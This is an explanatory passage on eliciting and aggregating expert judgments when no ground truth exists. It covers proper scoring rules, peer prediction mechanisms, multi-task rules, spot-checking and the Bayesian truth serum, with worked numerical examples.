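# Eliciting and combining expert judgments without ground truth: peer prediction, the Bayesian truth serum and the surprisingly popular answer

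## Why judgments that nobody can check are hard to reward

Peer prediction, the Bayesian truth serum and the surprisingly popular algorithm are methods for questioning a group of people when nobody can check their answers. They belong to a field between economics and computer science called information elicitation without verification. Much of its literature follows from a 2004 paper in which Dražen Prelec of MIT introduced the Bayesian truth serum. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 such methods and found the experimental evidence for them sparse and weak.

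The questions in this report lack an accessible ground truth, meaning a correct answer known from some source other than the people answering. Such questions are common. Governments adopt policies without ever seeing what would have happened otherwise. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) points out that social media platforms must decide whether a post is misinformation when no authority can settle the matter. Long-run risks from artificial intelligence also raise such questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and generalist forecasters argued about these risks for four months and neither side changed the other's views much.

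### Elicitation and aggregation

Anyone who consults a group of experts faces two separate problems: getting each respondent to report what he or she really believes (elicitation) and combining the reports into one answer (aggregation). Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum address elicitation with rules for paying respondents. The surprisingly popular algorithm is an aggregation rule that picks one of the answers respondents have already given.

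Eliciting honest, careful judgments and combining them are separate problems. An honest panel can still return a wrong majority, and no rule for combining answers can make up for a panel's lack of effort. Lehmann accordingly treats combining forecasts as an analysis after the fact, unrelated to how the forecasts were produced. In practice the two problems overlap. The surprisingly popular algorithm uses respondents' predictions of one another's votes, which a respondent could falsify to help a favorite answer win. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, suggest truth-serum payments to guard against that.

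### Signals, priors and equilibria

An example with coins introduces most of the vocabulary. An organizer has two bent coins. The heads-coin lands heads three times in four, and the tails-coin one time in four. The organizer picks one of them with equal probability and tosses it once in private for each respondent. The question is which coin the organizer picked.

The toss that a respondent sees is that respondent's *signal*. Before the toss everyone gives the heads-coin a probability of one half, and this shared starting point is the *common prior*. A respondent who sees heads then revises the probability by Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how well it predicted the evidence:

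(0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.75.

The same respondent can work out what a neighbor probably saw. With probability 0.75 the coin is the heads-coin, which shows heads three times in four, and with probability 0.25 it is the tails-coin, which shows heads one time in four. The chance that the neighbor saw heads is therefore 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, up from 0.5 before the toss. A respondent's own evidence thus helps predict other people's answers, and all the methods in this field use that link.

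The tosses are nevertheless *conditionally independent*. Someone who already knew which coin was being tossed would learn nothing about his neighbor's toss from his own. If two respondents had watched the same toss, their reports would not be conditionally independent, and together would provide only as much evidence as one toss.

Both assumptions are hard to satisfy. Under a common prior, two experts can differ only because they have seen different things. But Lehmann notes that respondents in published forecasting data have very different priors.

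An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each respondent, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In a truthful equilibrium, honesty is each respondent's best choice if the others are honest. In an uninformative equilibrium, respondents do best by coordinating on reports that reveal nothing about the question. The same payment rule can have both kinds of equilibrium.

### Paying for accuracy when the outcome arrives

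Forecasts of events that soon happen or fail to happen have a clean solution. Suppose an expert states a probability z that an event will occur. Under the logarithmic scoring rule the expert earns log z if it occurs and log(1 − z) if it does not. Both numbers are negative, so an organizer would add a fixed sum, which leaves the comparison between reports unchanged. An expert who really believes 90% expects to earn

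0.9 log z + 0.1 log(1 − z).

The slope of this expression is 0.9/z − 0.1/(1 − z). It is positive below z = 0.9, zero at 0.9 and negative above, so the expert does best by reporting 90%. With natural logarithms, the expected score is −0.33 for the honest report, −0.44 for a report of 70% and −0.47 for a report of 99%. The same steps show that an expert with any belief p does best by reporting p. A payment rule for probability forecasts that has this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

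Some plausible payments do not make honest reporting the best strategy. For example, an expert could report a probability z and earn z if the event occurred and 1 − z if it did not. If the expert believed the probability was 0.9, the expected reward would be 0.9z + 0.1(1 − z), which is highest at z = 1. Any expert with a belief above one half would likewise do best by claiming certainty.

Under a proper scoring rule, experts maximize their expected score by reporting honestly, whatever the other experts report. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy. Lehmann adds that this holds for risk-neutral respondents, and concludes that an organizer should score reports against the truth whenever it is available, rather than use peer-based methods. Honesty remains the best strategy even if the organizer will check a report with only a small probability, because this scales down the expected score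 of every possible report by the same factor. Researchers could ask experts whether ten studies would replicate and rerun one at random, and honesty would still be the best policy on all ten. If the probability of checking is zero, every report gets the same score, so experts have no incentive to be honest.

Prediction markets depend on outcomes in the same way. Participants trade contracts whose final value depends on a future event, and Srinivasan and colleagues cite successes with elections, infectious diseases and the replication of experiments. A separate market for each possible action could address policy questions, but these markets would still settle on some eventual outcome, and their prices may not measure what the action causes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mask mandate. A forecaster may think that a mandate would save lives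 and also that politicians will impose one only if many people are dying. That forecaster correctly predicts more deaths with a mandate than without one, and a reader of the two forecasts would wrongly conclude that masks cause deaths.

### Four ways to lack an outcome

Lehmann sorts unverifiable information into four classes, according to who can observe it and when.

- Only the respondent ever observes it. A participant in a drug trial reports side effects, or whether he drank alcohol during the trial. Lehmann also places the effects of policies here, and long-term forecasts, since the person who asks may not live to see the result.
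- The person who asks will observe it later. A manager wants a forecast of next quarter's demand. Proper scoring rules work here, so this class is unverifiable only for the time being.
- The respondent observed it in the past and nobody can observe it now. An eyewitness describes a crime to a police officer who was not there.
- The event itself would make the reward worthless. A manager asks for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt, or a government asks for the probability of a catastrophic pandemic.

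Even a proper scoring rule with a guaranteed outcome fails for the last class. Suppose an expert believes that a firm will fail with probability p and reports a probability z, and the firm owes the expert a score at the end of the quarter. If the firm fails, it pays nothing, so the expected reward is (1 − p) times the payment if it survives. Under the logarithmic rule, that payment is highest at z = 0, whatever p is, so the expert does best by reporting that bankruptcy is impossible. Forecasts of human extinction have this defect and often a second one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) observe in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the most relevant questions may take decades to resolve, and the answer may then come too late to use.

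Lehmann's scheme assumes that respondents care about their reward and not about what the asker does with the answer. Advisers with political convictions do care how the answer is used, and Lehmann treats them as a different problem that needs different payment rules. Many expert panels on contested questions probably include such advisers.

### Why paying for agreement fails

When there is no outcome to score a judgment against, the obvious substitute is to score it against other people's answers. The best-known example is the ESP game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish described in 2004. Two players see the same image, type words independently, and score when their words match. The game has produced labels for over a hundred million images, so rewarding agreement can be useful.

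Payment for agreement is bad at bringing out what only one person knows. In Lehmann's example, the image shows a lynx, and one player recognizes it as an Iberian lynx. She doubts that her partner will, so she does better to write "lynx". Waggoner and Chen (2014) proved a general version of this in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*. They showed that payment for agreement has an equilibrium in which players answer from their common knowledge, meaning what both know, both know that the other knows, and so on.

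The coins show when the damage occurs. Suppose each respondent reports the toss and earns a dollar for matching a neighbor. With a fair draw between the coins, honesty is an equilibrium, since a respondent who saw heads expects an honest neighbor to have seen heads too, with probability 0.625. Now let the organizer pick the heads-coin nine times in ten, and let everyone know it. A respondent who sees tails still gives the heads-coin a probability of

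(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.75,

and so expects the neighbor to have seen heads with probability 0.625. Reporting "heads" now wins more often than the truth does. The payment discourages honesty for exactly those respondents who have surprising news.

Karger and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for forecasters whose reward depends on predicting another team's median forecast. A forecaster who has read a relevant article in an uncommon language is better off ignoring it if the other team has not seen it. Their remedy is to make the other team large. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5%. This helps with evidence that many people might come across, but much less with an insight that takes years of specialized work.

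Agreement is also easy to fake. In an example from the same paper, three forecasters win a prize only if they all submit the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. All three may write 500 million after serious modeling, 100 million after a quick search, or zero after no work at all. Each of these outcomes is an equilibrium, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. The organizer doesn't know the true number, so they can't tell whether a shared answer came from careful work.

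More elaborate payments can improve on this only with added assumptions. Waggoner and Chen showed that no mechanism without verification can reliably elicit anything finer than common knowledge unless its designer restricts how respondents' information may be structured. They also found that uninformative equilibria are virtually impossible to remove. A designer who wants to elicit private knowledge therefore has to make assumptions such as a common prior and conditional independence, and the method's results are only as good as the fit between those assumptions and the actual panel.

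### Why a majority of honest voters can be wrong

Majority voting also loses private knowledge, when the votes are counted. Suppose the organizer still chooses the heads-coin nine times in ten, and a thousand honest respondents vote on which coin is in play. If it is the tails-coin, about 750 of them have seen tails. Each of the 750 still thinks the heads-coin is more likely, at 75%, and votes for it, as do the other 250. The vote is unanimous and wrong, although anyone who could see all the tosses would know the answer almost at once, because three more tails than heads is enough to make the tails-coin more likely. The vote fails even though everyone reasons correctly, because each vote takes the same prior into account and the total therefore counts that prior a thousand times.

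Prelec and colleagues found this pattern when they asked art professionals to place twentieth-century works in price ranges. The professionals know that works worth more than $30,000 are rare, and can sensibly rely on that when judging an unfamiliar piece. The average professional had a 30% chance of judging a $100,000 work correctly, but the majority of the panel put such a work above $30,000 only 10% of the time. Averages of numerical estimates have a similar weakness because judges' errors are correlated. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) trace much of that correlation to information the judges share.

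### Why honest experts may still need scoring

If experts have no wish to deceive, just asking them is often enough. Lehmann says that plain asking mostly works well and treats it as the benchmark that any payment scheme has to beat, warning that a badly chosen scheme can distract respondents or teach them to collude.

The best argument for scoring judgments is that it encourages effort. Thinking through a hard question takes time, and a flat fee pays the same for a guess. Lehmann describes an experiment by Aurélien Baillon, Cem Peker and Sophie van der Zee in which participants had to say which of two boxes of marbles was the "true" one, and could do extra unpaid tasks to draw another marble from it. Participants who bet on the real answer did extra tasks most often, followed by those whose reward depended on their peers' answers, then those with no incentive. More effort brought more accurate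 answers. Karger and colleagues likewise found that an unscored control group was less accurate than both forecasters scored against outcomes and forecasters scored on predicting a skilled team's forecasts.

Conformity is harder to correct with payments. Giberson's *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* summarizes a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and three colleagues, in which people's estimates converged after they learned others' estimates but did not become more accurate on average. Paying people for agreement would reward that convergence.

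False confidence can also be sincere. In the experiment in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, participants had an incentive to admit when they were unsure. Those who did so at the start learned more than those who began with a confident wrong answer, but confident wrong answers were frequent and social influence made the problem worse. When outcomes become known, a proper scoring rule penalizes overconfidence. Under the logarithmic rule, an expert who claims 99% for events that happen 90% of the time averages −0.47, instead of the −0.33 they would average by claiming 90%, and can see the loss. A score that depends only on colleagues' answers doesn't reveal the expert's overconfidence when the colleagues are overconfident in the same direction.

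## How peer prediction rewards honest reports

Peer prediction pays a respondent for how well her report predicts a colleague's report, and the two reports do not have to match. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; published in *Management Science* in 2005) for product ratings, academic reviewing and similar tasks. Researchers now use the name for a family of payment rules that score reports against other reports.

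### Turning a report into a forecast

Suppose an organizer asks reviewers to judge a manuscript that is equally likely to be good or poor. Each reviewer forms a private impression, called her signal, which is either high or low. The probability of a high signal is 0.8 if the manuscript is good and 0.3 if it is poor. The organizer and the reviewers know these probabilities, but nobody will learn whether the manuscript is good.

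A reviewer reports "high" or "low". The organizer works out what an honest reviewer with that impression would expect a colleague to report, and treats the result as her forecast. The organizer then uses a proper scoring rule to score the forecast against the report of a randomly chosen colleague.

After a high impression, the probability that the manuscript is good is 0.4/0.55 = 0.727 by Bayes' rule. The reviewer should therefore put the probability that a colleague has a high impression at 0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3 = 0.66. After a low impression, the probability that the manuscript is good is 0.1/0.45 = 0.222, and the probability that a colleague has a high impression is 0.41.

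With the logarithmic score, a report of "high" earns log 0.66 = −0.41 if the colleague also says "high" and log 0.34 = −1.09 if not. A report of "low" earns log 0.41 = −0.89 if the colleague says "high" and log 0.59 = −0.53 if not. A reviewer with a high impression who reports it expects 0.66 × (−0.41) + 0.34 × (−1.09) = −0.64. If she lies, she expects 0.66 × (−0.89) + 0.34 × (−0.53) = −0.77. The expected scores for both impressions are:

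| Impression | Reports "high" | Reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| High | −0.64 | −0.77 |
| Low | −0.81 | −0.68 |

Honesty is best in both rows if the colleague is honest, so this is a truthful equilibrium. The reviewer doesn't have to do the arithmetic as long as she trusts the organizer to do it correctly.

The method needs different signals to lead to different forecasts, a condition Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. They prove that the condition fails only by numerical coincidence.

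In this example a payment for agreement would also have worked, because a reviewer with a low impression expects her colleague to share it. Miller and colleagues give an example in which it would not. A good product pleases a customer 85% of the time and a bad one 45%. A disappointed customer still expects the next customer to be pleased, with probability 0.54, so a payment for agreement would lead her to hide her disappointment. Under the logarithmic score, she expects −0.69 if she reports honestly and about −0.75 if she falsely reports that she was pleased. Honesty scores better because her honest report lowers the forecast that the next customer will be pleased to 0.54, which matches her own belief, and she is scored on that forecast rather than on whether the next customer agrees with her.

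### Effort, risk and different priors

The same scores can reward effort. A reviewer who skips the manuscript and says "high" averages −0.72, while one who reads it and reports honestly averages −0.66. The organizer can widen this gap of 0.06 by multiplying all the scores. If reading takes time that the reviewer values at $10, each point must be worth at least $167. But at that rate, the payment to a reviewer who says "high" varies by about $114 depending on what one colleague says.

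Such swings matter because the proof assumes risk-neutral respondents. Miller et al. suggest paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, or averaging the score over several colleagues. Averaging removes the luck of which colleague is drawn, but not the uncertainty about the manuscript.

A more serious difficulty is that the reviewer has to accept the organizer's forecast. Suppose a skeptical reviewer thinks that only one manuscript in five is good, but her impression of this one is high, and she puts the chance that a colleague agrees at 0.5. The organizer will attribute to her a forecast of 0.66 if she says "high" and 0.41 if she says "low", and 0.41 is closer to what she believes. She expects a payment of −0.75 if she reports honestly and −0.71 if she lies, so the payment rewards her for lying. Miller and colleagues would let respondents report their priors separately, ideally before they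 see the item. They also expect that in many settings an organizer can estimate the priors from past ratings, and that most respondents will then trust the estimates. A panel that meets once to discuss a new question has no past ratings to use.

Knowledge about colleagues can cause a similar problem. In an example from the same paper, an economist on an interdisciplinary panel has some idea how the computer scientists will see a proposal. If the organizer asks only for her own opinion, she may shade it toward theirs to improve the forecast. The proposed remedy is to ask every panelist for a separate rating from the viewpoint of each discipline.

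### Why empty coordination can pay more

Suppose every reviewer reports "high" without opening the manuscript. Each then scores log 0.66 = −0.41, which is better than the −0.66 that honest reviewers average, and nobody has to do the work. This is an uninformative equilibrium, because a reviewer who switched to "low" while the others kept reporting "high" would score only −0.89. Everyone always reporting "low" is also an equilibrium, with a score of −0.53.

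Choosing better numbers would not remove the problem. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings for two respondents, one question and two possible answers. The proof shows that, in this case, any rule that asks only for the answer and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

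Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the reference colleague at random after the reports are in, which makes private deals harder but doesn't stop everyone from saying "high" out of a shared habit. They also show how to make the payments sum to zero, by charging each respondent another respondent's score. The whole group then can't raise everyone's pay by colluding, but colluding still lets everyone skip the reading. Laboratory tests of whether people coordinate like this have given mixed results, which a later section describes.

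### Comparing answers across many questions

The original method also requires the organizer to know how signals are correlated. An organizer who doesn't know this can ask the respondents, as the Bayesian truth serum does, or give each of them many similar questions, as *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) explains. Using many questions also deals with respondents who always say "high".

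Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh devised a rule of this kind in 2013 for questions with two possible answers. A reviewer earns a dollar if she and a colleague give the same answer about the same manuscript. She loses a dollar if her answer about a second manuscript matches the colleague's answer about a third. Neither knows beforehand which manuscripts will determine the bonus and which the penalty.

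With the probabilities used above, two honest reviewers agree about the same manuscript 63% of the time, while their answers about different manuscripts match 50.5% of the time by chance. Honest reviewers therefore earn an average of 12.5 cents per bonus manuscript. If both always say "high", they win the dollar and lose it again every time. Random guessing also averages zero, because the rule pays only for agreement beyond what the reviewers' general habits would produce.

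The penalty also restores the incentive to report surprising observations. In the earlier coin example, the organizer picked the heads-coin nine times in ten, and a respondent who saw tails still put the probability that her neighbor saw heads at 0.625. If the organizer repeats the exercise many times, 70% of all tosses are heads. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) uses a version of the rule with the same expected payment, in which the penalty is the overall frequency of the respondent's answer. A respondent who saw tails then expects −0.075 from saying "heads" (0.625 − 0.70) and 0.075 from telling the truth (0.375 − 0.30).

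When a question has two possible answers and raters' signals are positively correlated, Dasgupta and Ghosh showed that honesty by everyone pays more than any other combination of strategies, except one in which everyone swaps the two labels. For questions with more answers, Shnayder and colleagues proved that this guarantee holds if seeing one answer makes a colleague less likely to see any other answer. "Does this animal swim, fly or walk?" probably meets the condition. Grades from one to five usually don't, because a grader who would give a one has reason to expect twos as well as ones from colleagues. Two graders can then earn more by agreeing to write "one" whenever they would honestly give a one or a two.

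Shnayder and colleagues checked this on 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, covering 104 grading questions. About a third of the questions with three possible grades met the condition, and none of those with four or five did.

Their remedy, the *correlated agreement* mechanism, treats neighboring grades as a match if they tend to occur together. For each pair of answers i and j, let

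Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i) P(j),

where P(i, j) is the probability that two honest respondents give i and j to the same question, and P(i) P(j) is the probability that they would do so on unrelated questions. The organizer counts i and j as agreeing whenever Δ(i, j) is positive, and otherwise pays the bonus and the penalty as before. Honest respondents collect all the positive values of Δ and none of the negative ones, and no pair of strategies can do better than that. A respondent who always gives the same answer averages zero, because the values in each row of Δ sum to zero.

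This guarantee is slightly weaker than Dasgupta and Ghosh's. No strategy earns more than honesty, and every strategy that ignores the signal earns strictly less, but some careless reports may earn as much as honest ones. If "ape" and "monkey" go together with the same other answers, a respondent can confuse them without earning less. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly best if no two rows and no two columns of the table of signs are identical. About half of the 104 grading questions had no such duplicates.

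The organizer needs only the signs of Δ, and can estimate them from the reports. To keep respondents from influencing the rule that scores them, Shnayder and colleagues split the questions into halves and score each half using signs estimated from the other. The number of questions their proof requires grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so it is about 16 times as large for five grades as for two.

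In 2016, Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck gave many of these rules a common explanation. Their mechanism pays for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one person's reports improves a guess about the other's. In the manuscript example, mutual information is 0.03 in natural-log units when both reviewers report honestly, and zero if either always says "high". Distorting or blurring the reports can't increase it. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes the mechanism as suitable for any finite set of signals, however they depend on one another. Shnayder and colleagues note that its guarantee holds in the limit of many questions.

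Kong later found a rule that needs few questions. In the two-answer version that Frongillo and colleagues describe, two respondents answer four questions, which the organizer splits into two pairs. A pair scores 1 if both respondents' answers change in the same direction from the first question to the second, −1 if they change in opposite directions, and 0 if either respondent gives the same answer twice. The organizer multiplies the two pairs' scores. As long as each respondent treats all four questions alike, honesty is at least as good as any other strategy, whatever the other respondent does.

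All these rules need questions that respondents regard as interchangeable before they look at them. The signals on one question must be independent of those on the others, and under correlated agreement the same pairs of answers must be positively correlated for every pair of respondents. The organizer must also shuffle the questions. Otherwise two reviewers could say "high" to odd-numbered manuscripts and "low" to even-numbered ones, and agree every time while being penalized only about half the time. A journal with hundreds of submissions may come close to meeting these conditions. A panel judging the effect of one carbon tax has no supply of similar questions, and ten questions about the same tax would not be independent.

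### Cheap signals

Even when the manuscripts are shuffled, reviewers can coordinate their answers using features of the manuscripts themselves. Suppose half of the manuscripts are long, length has nothing to do with quality, and every reviewer answers "high" for long manuscripts and "low" for short ones. Any two reviewers then always agree about the same manuscript, while their answers about different manuscripts match half the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, they average 50 cents per bonus manuscript, four times what honest reviewers earn. With two possible answers, this is the highest average the rule can pay.

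Length is easy to observe here, so respondents can coordinate on it without examining the question. Shnayder and colleagues noted this danger in image labeling, where labelers could base their answers on the color of the top-left pixel. Their mechanism discourages such coordination only if honest answers are correlated and varied enough to earn more than coordinated ones.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that no clever design can rule the problem out. They assume the following:

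- The organizer pays on the basis of the reports alone and never compares any of them with ground truth.
- The payment rule works without knowledge of how the signals are distributed, and for any number of respondents from three upward.
- Respondents can observe at least two signals about each item, and the rule could elicit either one. If respondents could see nothing else, reporting that signal honestly would be an equilibrium.
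- The signal that the organizer wants takes effort to observe, and the cheap signal takes none.

To prove this, suppose the low-effort signal happens to be distributed across respondents exactly as the wanted one is. The organizer then receives the same pattern of reports whichever signal the respondents use, and pays the same on average. Respondents who use the low-effort signal save effort, so they are all better off than under honest reporting. Even if both signals took no effort to observe, in some settings the honest equilibrium still wouldn't be the most rewarding one for everybody, because the organizer can't tell which signal the reports contain and reporting the wanted signal would pay more only by luck.

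This result does not contradict earlier guarantees that honest reporting earns the highest reward, because those guarantees assume that each respondent has only one signal per item. Gao and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic because anyone can glance at an essay and see its length, formatting and grammatical errors.

The problem remains even if the organizer knows the distribution of the wanted signal. Under the original method, reviewers who go by length score −0.47 on average, compared with −0.66 for honest ones. The argument about identical distributions doesn't depend on what the organizer knows.

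The theorem shows that, for every rule of this kind, low-effort signals earn respondents more than honest reports in at least one setting, but not necessarily in all. Honest reporting remains an equilibrium. Respondents who want to exploit a low-effort signal must also settle on the same one, which is hard for strangers if several features are equally obvious. Experts in the same camp may find it easier, as a later section discusses.

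### Occasional checks by trusted evaluators

Gao and colleagues propose dropping the first of these assumptions. For example, in a large class, a teaching assistant can grade some of the essays that students have graded. With some probability, the organizer has a trusted evaluator judge the item and pays the respondent for agreeing with that judgment. Otherwise the respondent gets a flat payment.

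A very small chance of checking is enough to keep a respondent honest about a belief she already holds, but forming a belief takes effort, and that sets a minimum. Let c be the cost of the effort, A the expected reward in a check after honest work, and B the best expected reward without it. Working pays if the probability of a check is at least

p = c / (A − B).

Suppose the trusted evaluator is as accurate as a reviewer, and the organizer pays reviewers for agreeing with the evaluator under the same bonus-and-penalty rule as before, but with stakes of $100. An honest reviewer averages $12.50 for each checked manuscript, and one who judges by length averages zero. If reading costs $2.50, the organizer has to check 20% of the manuscripts. Each reviewer then does best to read and report honestly, whatever the others do.

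In this example, using peer prediction on the unchecked manuscripts increases the number of checks needed. Reviewers who go by length would earn $50 on each unchecked manuscript and nothing on a checked one. Honest reviewers would earn $12.50 on either, or $10 after the cost of reading. Honesty becomes as profitable as going by length only when the organizer checks 80% of the manuscripts. The organizer could instead try to make honesty as profitable for a single reviewer while the others still go by length, but this would require checking 84%, since a lone honest reader no longer agrees with her colleagues.

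Gao and colleagues proved that flat pay never requires more checks than peer prediction, however much respondents mind making an effort, as long as the peer-prediction mechanism meets one condition. If respondents didn't mind effort and there were no checks, coordinating on the best no-effort strategy would have to be an equilibrium that pays them better than honesty. Gao and colleagues showed that every applicable mechanism they knew of meets this condition, assuming that the low-effort signal is equally likely to point to each answer, that the checks use the bonus-and-penalty reward, and, for mechanisms that also collect forecasts, that the scoring rule is symmetric. Flat pay also works by persuading one person at a time, while peer prediction requires a whole group to give up a no-effort strategy that suits them.

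The authors had already used such a system for peer grading in a large class over three years and found that it worked well. They also describe an independent proposal by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues that keeps peer prediction but arranges the graders in a tree. Trusted graders check the top layer, and peer prediction determines the rewards for graders in each lower layer. If graders in the top layer have enough incentive to be honest, honesty is the only equilibrium in every layer, provided that all graders know which layer they are in.

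These designs need a trusted evaluator, who may make mistakes but must be unbiased. The evaluator's judgment must also be closer to what careful respondents see than to what respondents can see with little effort. Such an evaluator is easy to find for student essays. For a question that nobody can check, the best substitute is probably someone who spends much longer on it than the respondents do. If the question is contested, the two sides may not accept the same person.

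### Graded beliefs and yes-or-no answers

So far each reviewer's impression has been either high or low. Real impressions come in degrees, so a respondent who must answer "high" or "low" has to decide where to draw the line. Frongillo and colleagues studied peer prediction in this setting. In their main example, a respondent's impression is the sum of two random quantities, one shared by everyone and one her own, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The organizer announces a threshold and asks respondents to say "high" if their impression is above it.

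Suppose respondents are paid only for agreeing with each other, and the threshold for saying "high" is 0.1. A respondent with an impression of 0.11 should say "high". But she thinks a colleague's impression is probably nearer the average than her own and has only a 48% chance of exceeding 0.1, so she does better to say "low". If respondents like her do so, the threshold rises to, say, 0.13, and those just above 0.13 then have the same reason to switch. The threshold keeps rising until everyone says "low" to everything. A threshold below zero falls instead, moving toward everyone saying "high". Only a threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, and any small disturbance upsets it.

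Dasgupta and Ghosh's many-question rule prevents this collapse but creates a different distortion. With a demanding threshold of 1, about 24% of impressions count as "high". A reviewer whose impression is just below 1 should say "low", but she gives a colleague a 34% chance of saying "high", well above the usual 24%. Saying "high" therefore earns her about 0.34 − 0.24 = 0.10, and saying "low" earns her about −0.10. By the paper's formulas, every reviewer with an impression between 0.27 and 1, nearly a fifth of all reviewers, gains by saying "high" against instructions.

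As reviewers adjust to one another, the threshold falls to zero and stays there. Half of the manuscripts then get a "high", whatever standard the organizer announced. The reports still contain information, but the organizer no longer determines what "high" means. Frongillo and colleagues found that the threshold also settles at zero under Kong's determinant rule and a variant of the Bayesian truth serum.

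The result depends on how impressions are distributed. If they fall into well-separated clusters, few respondents are near a threshold between clusters, and the simple high-or-low model is a fair approximation. With three distinct clusters and little individual noise, the Dasgupta and Ghosh rule has two stable thresholds, one on either side of the middle cluster. The problem is worst when beliefs vary smoothly, which is probably common when experts have to turn a probability into a yes or no.

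Miller and colleagues had already proved that an organizer can elicit honest coarse reports if items are of only two types and stronger signals always favor the good type. Their method divides the probability that an item is good into equal intervals and uses a quadratic scoring rule, and it requires the organizer to know the signal distributions. Miller and colleagues left more complex cases open.

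Frongillo and colleagues propose asking for more detail than the organizer needs. Respondents choose among three or four grades, and the organizer pays them by correlated agreement, then merges the grades into "high" and "low". With three grades and fairly precise impressions, stable dividing lines appear at about −0.5 and 0.5, and the organizer can use either one as the threshold. With four grades, if neighboring grades count as agreeing, this works even when impressions are noisy. The organizer can choose among a few thresholds but still can't set one freely.

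*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids thresholds by asking for rankings. Each respondent ranks several items, and the organizer pays her for every pair that she and a random colleague put in the same order. Paying for agreement is safe here because neither item in a pair is the favorite before anyone looks, so a respondent has no popular opinion to report instead of her own. If she finds one item even slightly better, she should expect a colleague to lean the same way.

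The proof requires that the items be interchangeable beforehand and that each respondent be more likely to see two items in their true order than in reverse. Respondents may differ in accuracy. If they all know that one manuscript comes from a famous laboratory, the items are no longer interchangeable and the proof no longer applies.

When the conditions hold and colleagues are honest, a respondent who reports honestly is at least as likely to reach any given level of pay as one who lies. The result therefore also applies to risk-averse respondents. The further claim that respondents earn the most when everyone is honest assumes that they cannot coordinate on an outside ordering of the items, such as the items' numbers on a list. For example, reviewers who all ranked manuscripts by length would agree on every pair without reporting their honest judgments.

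## How the Bayesian truth serum scores answers

The peer prediction method of Miller and colleagues works only if the organizer already knows how one reviewer's impression predicts another's. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum gets this information from the respondents. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and gives a *vote prediction*, an estimate of the percentage of respondents who will choose each answer. The organizer pays for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. An organizer who knows nothing about the subject can therefore use the method, even on a question that nobody has asked before.

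### The two parts of the score

A respondent who chooses answer k receives the score

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

- x̄ₖ is the fraction of respondents who chose answer k.
- ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k. To find it, the organizer averages the logarithms of the predictions and converts the result back.
- yⱼ is the respondent's own prediction for answer j, and Σⱼ adds up the terms for all the possible answers.
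- α is a positive number, chosen by the organizer, that sets the weight of the predictions.

The first term is the *information score*. If 10% of respondents choose an answer for which the mean prediction was 5%, everyone who chose it gets log 2 = 0.69. If the mean prediction was 25%, they get log 0.4 = −0.92. A rare answer can therefore score higher than a popular one.

The second term is the *prediction score*, a penalty that is zero for a perfect prediction and grows with the error. It is a proper scoring rule, so a respondent does best by predicting the frequencies she expects.

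The reason the information score should reward honesty is less obvious. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain it with a survey that asks whether people have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have exaggerated will probably think the practice is more common than others do. They should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the group's average prediction. People who have never exaggerated should expect the same of "no". In both cases, it doesn't matter whether they believe they are in the majority.

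The argument requires people to treat their own answers as evidence about others, and experiments show that they do. In 1977 Lee Ross and two colleagues asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Students who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be willing than students who refused. Psychologists called this a false consensus effect, but Robyn Dawes later argued that it can be a rational inference from a sample of one.

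### Why honesty pays

Prelec's 2004 paper illustrates the mechanism with a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to land heads every time. Each respondent tosses it once in private. A respondent who sees tails knows the coin is fair and predicts that half of the group will report tails. A respondent who sees heads lowers the probability of a fair coin from 1/2 to 1/3, and so predicts that 1/6 of the group will report tails.

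A respondent who saw tails expects half of the others to have seen tails and predict 1/2 for tails, and the other half to have seen heads and predict 1/6. The geometric mean of these predictions is 0.29. She expects tails to make up half of the reports, so "tails" would have an information score of log(0.5/0.29) = 0.55. The predictions for heads would be 1/2 and 5/6, with a geometric mean of 0.65, so "heads" would score −0.26.

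A respondent who saw heads expects to score 0.04 by saying so, because "heads" scores −0.26 if the coin is fair and 0.18 if it always lands heads. If she says "tails" and the coin always lands heads, she is the only person in a very large group to give that answer. Its frequency is then close to zero, so its logarithm is a very large negative number, which gives her an enormous penalty.

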